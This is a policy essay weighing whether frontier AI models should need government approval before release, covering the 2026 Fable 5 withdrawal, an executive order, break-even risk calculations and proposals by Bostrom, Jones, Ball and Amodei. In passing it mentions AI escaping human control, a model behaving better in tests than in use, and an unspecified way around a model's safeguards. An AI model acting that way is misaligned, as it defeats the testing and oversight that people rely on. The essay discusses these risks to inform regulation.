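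Alex Tabarrok did the most to popularize the invisible graveyard, but it is less clear than this suggests that he opposes requiring approval for AI models. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025), a post that appears to be his, is about drugs that AI helps to discover. It agrees with Ball that these drugs will strain the FDA's approval system, but doesn't discuss whether an agency should approve AI models. The post does complicate one of the harms of delay that Out of Control lists, later drug discovery. If new drugs will wait in a long line at the FDA, getting an AI model a month earlier may mostly make the line longer.

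### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to its new model, Mythos, because hackers could have used it to attack critical infrastructure. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order in response. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported his saying that future models that might create such vulnerabilities would go through a process and be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug."

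Hassett's remark drew quick reactions. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* quoted Henry Miller, the former FDA physician who told the insulin story, and his coauthor David Henderson: "too often a regulator unfamiliar with a new technology is a fearful regulator." The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, partly retracted the remark, promising that President Trump would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy."

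The draft order that followed was much milder than Hassett's remark. It would have let developers choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it more widely. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks was reportedly worried that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing regime and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China.

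Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump before the signing was due, but according to TRT World, Musk and Meta said they spoke to him only after he had decided. The industry was also divided. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored voluntary vetting. More than 60 of Trump's political allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

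Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It cut the 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" in the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought the order was otherwise much the same as the earlier version. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The 30-day period comes before a developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models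 authorizes mandatory licensing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days later, on June 12, the government took a model off the market anyway. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use with more safeguards. Officials ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

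Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around some of the model's safeguards. The company said that it knew of no resulting harm, that other public models could do the same things, and that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect. It wrote that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic is an interested party, but its account describes the danger critics see in a "proven safe" standard. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so early cooperation hadn't protected the company.

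In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Meanwhile, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the administration's request. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and users got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities future frontier models before release.

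Anthropic's statement includes no estimate of how much its users lost during the 19 days. The company's other models stayed available, so the loss was the difference between Fable 5 and the next-best model, plus the trouble of switching. The affected users were easy to identify. A recall takes away something customers already have, so they know what they are missing, unlike patients who have never heard of a delayed drug.

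### Fear of blame or political hostility

Ball explains the episode with a parable in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. In a country with no FDA, a company develops a drug that cures a major cancer but is lethal at a slightly higher dose. The government offers a voluntary safety check, which the company skips because it has done its own study. A handful of patients are hospitalized. The company says this is normal for a drug that could save millions, but the government bans it indefinitely. The government gives more weight to the visible patients than to the much larger number the drug would have saved, as the blame asymmetry predicts.

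In the real case, by Anthropic's account, officials had seen a weakness but no one had been hurt. They might still have feared blame, since an official who knew of the weakness and did nothing would be in serious trouble if someone later exploited it. But Ball himself gives a lot of weight to a rival explanation, the bad relations between the administration and Anthropic. The company had quarreled with the administration over military uses of its models, and the Defense Department had labeled it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic also supported Democratic candidates. Bove cites a report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

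The treatment of OpenAI helps separate the two explanations. The government left GPT-5.5 on the market, although Sacks had said it was about as capable as Mythos, which suggests hostility to Anthropic mattered. But two weeks later the administration restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and hostility doesn't explain that, since Sacks had praised the company. Officials may have become more cautious about powerful models in general or wanted to look consistent. The episode is therefore weak evidence for the blame asymmetry, but decent evidence that officials with no fixed procedure can be both overcautious and partisan.

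It is stronger evidence against the premise that nothing offsets the pressure toward caution. The benefits lost by delaying AI have organized defenders, including some of the richest people in the world, and they got a presidential signing canceled and a review period cut by two-thirds. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that they had sympathizers inside Hassett's council. Klein and Tabarrok say that drug companies keep quiet because they fear the FDA, but Anthropic publicly disputed the order against it the day the order arrived, and had its model back within three weeks.

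However, these defenders don't represent everyone who would lose from a delay. Developers will fight for a model they are about to sell, but nobody lobbies for the hospital that would have used it to detect a rare disease, or for the startup that gave up on building a model of its own.

### Oversight the critics would accept

Most of these critics accept some government role. *Out of Control* supports voluntary testing, shared standards, rapid responses to specific threats and early access for people who defend computer networks. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests models by agreement with their developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a developer who volunteers releases its model later than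 one who doesn't, but they think the security gain outweighs this delay. They also ask whether CAISI has enough staff, since developers recently released six models in three months.

Another option is to rely on liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends using the general tools of the common law, which judges adapt case by case, instead of new statutes written for AI. Under this approach, a developer could release a model without permission, and people it harmed could sue. This avoids wrongful delay, but it works only if the victims can trace the harm to the model and the developer can pay damages.

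Ball prefers private verifiers, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who separates political questions from technical ones. Voters and their representatives would decide, for example, how much catastrophic risk to tolerate. Private bodies, supervised by a public authority, would then compete to develop tests of whether a model meets that standard. Competition should give the verifiers a reason to work quickly and keep up with the technology. It also gives developers a reason to pick the most lenient verifier, so the system's safety depends heavily on how well the public authority supervises them.

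Ball wants Congress to limit what officials can do with test results, whoever does the testing. The FDA can reject a drug only on grounds set out in statute. It has to explain its objections in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball writes that the administration didn't seem to know what would satisfy it. He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, which has an interest in how AI models are regulated, but people without that interest agree with him. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" but the informal system "somehow worse". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also want a codified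 process.

These protections would help against arbitrary or vindictive decisions. They would do much less about honest overcaution, because the FDA already has all of them, and the invisible graveyard argument was invented to criticize the FDA. Out of Control addresses overcaution more directly by demanding that any safety evaluation also count the benefits lost to delay. A fixed time limit like the order's 30 days also addresses it more directly, although the FDA's record with deadlines suggests that reviewers may rush.

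### Federal oversight in December 2026

The United States still has no formal licensing of AI models. The departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled it out in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

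The accord provides for outside auditors, who are closer to Hadfield's private verifiers than to an FDA. But her design also needs a public authority with the power to supervise the verifiers.

Only Congress can provide the statutory limits that Ball and Londoño want. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the incoming members to favor much stricter rules than the White House does. He hopes the threat of a veto will push the two sides toward a narrow law aimed at the main risks.

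## The case that catastrophic risk changes the calculation

Safety advocates can accept most of the invisible graveyard argument and still want frontier models to need an agency's approval. Delay does lead to deaths, and officials may well undercount them. But critics developed the argument for products that harm a limited number of people before someone notices and withdraws them. Advocates fear that a future AI model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, or could escape human control. Either might kill billions of people and leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Reviews could be worth the delay even if reviewers almost never found a problem, because the disaster they might prevent is so large.

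### What a review has to achieve

A delay costs the lives that the product would have saved in the meantime. A review that lowers the probability of a catastrophe saves, on average, that reduction multiplied by the number of people the catastrophe would kill. The two are equal when:

reduction in probability = (lives lost per year of delay × years of delay) ÷ lives lost in the catastrophe

This is the break-even risk reduction. A review that achieves more than this saves more lives than it costs. Here is what a one-month delay gives with invented inputs:

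| Lives lost per year of delay | Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 billion | about 1 in 96,000 |
| 60 million | 8 billion | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | none: the delay never pays |

Roughly sixty million people die each year from all causes, so the second row describes a model that would end death as soon as it came out. In the third row, the delay causes about 83,000 deaths, eight times as many as the accident could, so the review would cause more deaths than it prevented even if the accident were otherwise certain. Supporters of strict nuclear rules also reasoned from rare disasters, but a meltdown is much closer to the accident in the third row than to the one in the first.

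The break-even figure is how much the review must reduce the probability of catastrophe, not the probability itself. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe. If the review would catch and stop one dangerous model in a thousand, it lowers that probability by 1 in 100,000, which isn't enough to justify a month's delay even in the first row. If it would stop one in ten, the reduction is 1 in 1,000, which justifies the delay in both of the first two rows. So besides showing that the risk is large, advocates need tests that can find a dangerous model and an agency that can stop it.

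### Tiny probabilities and foreign rivals

*Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, takes the argument from scale about as far as it can go. It argues that if governments accept that AI may soon transform the world, then "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" is worth the cost. Its first recommendations are milder, such as reporting and transparency rules, and it aims to avoid significant barriers to innovation.

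Critics reply that this reasoning could justify anything. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In a 2021 interview listed in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), the science writer Tom Chivers said that AI was a plausible existential risk but that it felt as if he were in a Pascal's mugging. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether governments should halt progress over risks that nobody can quantify accurately. It adds that estimates ought to start from the base rate of human extinction, which is zero. That base rate is weak evidence, because if humans had gone extinct, nobody would be left to record it.

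Many experts don't think the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is tiny. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. These are guesses, but someone who believes the risk is 5% isn't basing a decision on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, as in Pascal's mugging.

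The objection is harder to answer when it is about the reduction in risk. Nobody can measure whether a review lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 96,000. The review might raise the probability by as much, for example by holding back a model that would have helped stop a pandemic. Tiny increases in risk matter as much as tiny reductions, so the case for a review is convincing only if its effect is large enough for us to be fairly sure of its direction. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make the related point that imagining the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule, and that any such exercise should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

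Review also reduces the risk less when rival developers can release equally dangerous models. Suppose the review would stop half of all dangerous models, but nine times out of ten a developer outside the agency's reach releases something equally dangerous soon afterwards. With a 1% risk, the review lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 200. The review is still justified in the first row of the table, but not in the second.

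Other countries might copy the rules instead. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe used to regulate drugs less strictly than the United States but moved toward the American approach, although people might have expected a race to the bottom. They also think regulators could detect the training of frontier models because it takes so much computing power. The drug precedent is encouraging but limited, since a foreign military could use a powerful model without needing approval to sell it.

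### Whether future people count

So far the calculation has counted only people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about the harm done by delay, both counting and not counting future people, and reached very different answers.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applies something like the invisible graveyard argument to space settlement, but concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, and he says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten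 million years. He adds that people who care only about those already alive, or sure to be born, can't reason this way. They have to weigh the risk of extinction against the chance that people alive today die of old age before the benefits arrive.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that second case for AI much more capable than any human. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and they live about 1,400 more years. Launching it now beats never launching it if

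(1 − probability of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any probability below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

An approval agency would usually be choosing between now and later, though, and Bostrom models that too. He assumes that safety work steadily lowers the risk while people go on dying. The best time to wait is

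t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk falls by 10% of its current value each year, the formula recommends launching at once when it starts at 5%, waiting about eight months when it starts at 20%, and waiting about nine years when it starts at 50%. At 5%, a year of safety work removes only half a percentage point of risk, while one person in 40 dies waiting.

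But an annual death rate of one in 40 is too high. It would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, while Bostrom's own daily figure comes to about 62 million a year. The 40-year average is reasonable for a whole lifetime, but most people alive today are not about to die, so the model overstates the harm of a short delay by a factor of about three.

Bostrom's more detailed models give more support to a review before release. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly, and he often finds that a pause of months or a few years at that point is worthwhile. A 30-day or 90-day review would fit easily into such a pause. Safety tests also help if decision-makers act on the results. He is warier of leaving the pause to governments, which might create paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing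 the real dangers, or drive the work to less scrupulous developers.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom cautions in a note posted with the paper that he set aside the analysis that counts future people, so the paper doesn't settle which timing is best overall.

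This disagreement matters less than it seems for a one-month review. A decent test might beat the break-even figures in the table, which count only people alive today. How much future people count becomes decisive when the proposed delay is many years.

### Trading growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies a different benefit, higher incomes. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Under those assumptions, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). He puts the ratio in the United States today at about six.

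How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being levels off faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the target ratio falls to five, below the current six, so they shouldn't start. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

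Neither the number of people nor the rate at which we discount the future affects this model's result. This is consistent with *Astronomical Waste* because the two are about different choices. Jones compares getting the extra growth with never getting it, so future people gain from growth and lose from extinction in the same proportion as everyone else. *Astronomical Waste* considers delay, and if AI is late, people born after it arrives lose little from the wait but would still lose everything to extinction. Approval regulation is supposed to delay AI, not stop it permanently, so counting future people favors it.

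Jones makes one big exception to his caution, for AI that also helps people live longer. He finds that large risks are then acceptable, because both the benefit and the loss are measured in years of life. This is consistent with Bostrom's 2026 paper and suggests that the strongest argument against delay is about medicine rather than economic growth.

In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much we should spend on making AI safer, assuming that someone will build it. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if the lives of future generations are given no value. The exceptions are scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones has to guess how well the spending would work, but his result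 suggests a compromise between speed and safety. A well-funded agency could test more thoroughly in the same time, which would reduce the risk further without lengthening the delay.

### Blame for a disaster nobody has seen

The blame asymmetry depends on visible victims, and a disaster without precedent has no earlier victims. An official who prevents one can't prove that she did, because to everyone else she seems to have held up a harmless model. Frances Kelsey got her medal because thalidomide had already injured children in countries that had allowed it. After human extinction, nobody would be left to hold officials accountable. The same theory of blame can therefore predict too little regulation of catastrophic risk.

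This is an inference from the theory, with only indirect evidence to support it. Carpenter and Ezell describe what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst harm on record is the worst that could happen. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to do much about AI before its effects were visible. Bostrom worries that if people call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the public will stop listening to them. Maxwell Tabarrok's case against putting governments in charge of AI rests on the same kind of neglect.

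His argument is awkward for advocates of approval, because officials who neglect unprecedented dangers won't necessarily look for them once they have a veto. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 is some evidence that officials will act before anyone is hurt, but they were worried about hacking, which is a familiar harm. An agency would probably need a legal duty to test for specific catastrophes.

### Narrow tests with a power to block

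Amodei proposes a duty of this kind. Until recently he favored disclosure, because he thought detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would have missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes these as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. They don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

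He now thinks that disclosure isn't enough, and his model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorize and inspect private testers. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and the law would have to guard against political favoritism.

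For drugs that AI helps to develop, Amodei wants nearly the reverse. He worries that the FDA and its European counterpart, whose pipelines typically take seven to eight years per drug, will delay a large number of good treatments. He suggests that they prepare to accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and create faster routes for drugs that work unusually well. The two positions are consistent because a bad drug can do great harm, as Vioxx did, but can't kill billions of people, so a long delay for a promising drug is much harder to justify.

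Limiting the veto to four risks answers some of the critics' complaints. For instance, an agency couldn't reject a model because it sometimes states falsehoods. But Amodei's list doesn't include a deadline for the review or a duty to count the benefits of release, which are the most direct protections against overcaution. His company could also afford the tests more easily than most.

Whether the tests would work is a harder problem. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with the conditions that let the FDA do its job, and find several differences:

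- **The product changes.** A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers and users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear which changes should need a new approval.
- **Danger can come before release.** A failed drug sits on a shelf, while someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. An agency might therefore have to approve training as well.
- **Nobody has a full list of harms.** Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and can count cases in large trials. AI testers mostly check for dangers that people have already imagined, and a model might behave better in tests than in use. Banks went through stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

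The last difference directly limits how much a review can reduce risk. Carpenter and Ezell consider it perhaps the greatest obstacle, along with enforcement, but they don't reject approval permanently. They think the FDA's combination of compulsory tests and a veto is worth studying, because companies test more carefully when they need permission, and behave better toward an agency that will also judge their next product. They point out that the FDA developed over decades. Under a 1906 law the government could only remove bad drugs from the market, and review before sale came later, as testing improved. Regulators could learn what to test for in AI from lighter rules, such as incident reporting. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that with this gradual approach, a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

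### Regulation meant to slow AI down

A few advocates of AI regulation don't mind if an agency is slow and clumsy. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* describes a proposal to reduce existential risk by deliberately overregulating AI, made by a writer using the name Norman Borlaug. When he wrote, forecasters expected AI as capable as humans in about 13 years, and he thought it reckless to rely entirely on a few researchers solving the technical safety problems by then. On this view, critics are right that regulators hold up progress, but the delay is the reason to support regulation.

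A ten-year slowdown would lead to far more deaths than a one-month review. If delay leads to 60 million deaths a year, the slowdown has to cut the probability of catastrophe by 7.5 percentage points to break even. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would have to believe that the slowdown removes three-quarters of it. At one million deaths a year, the required cut is only 0.125 percentage points, and if future people count, a much smaller cut would justify even a ten-year delay.

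Clumsy rules may also fail to improve safety much. They could delay safety research along with other AI work. If Bostrom is right that safety work goes fastest once the dangerous system exists, a slowdown years beforehand provides extra time when it is least useful. He also warns that people might decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one when it mattered.
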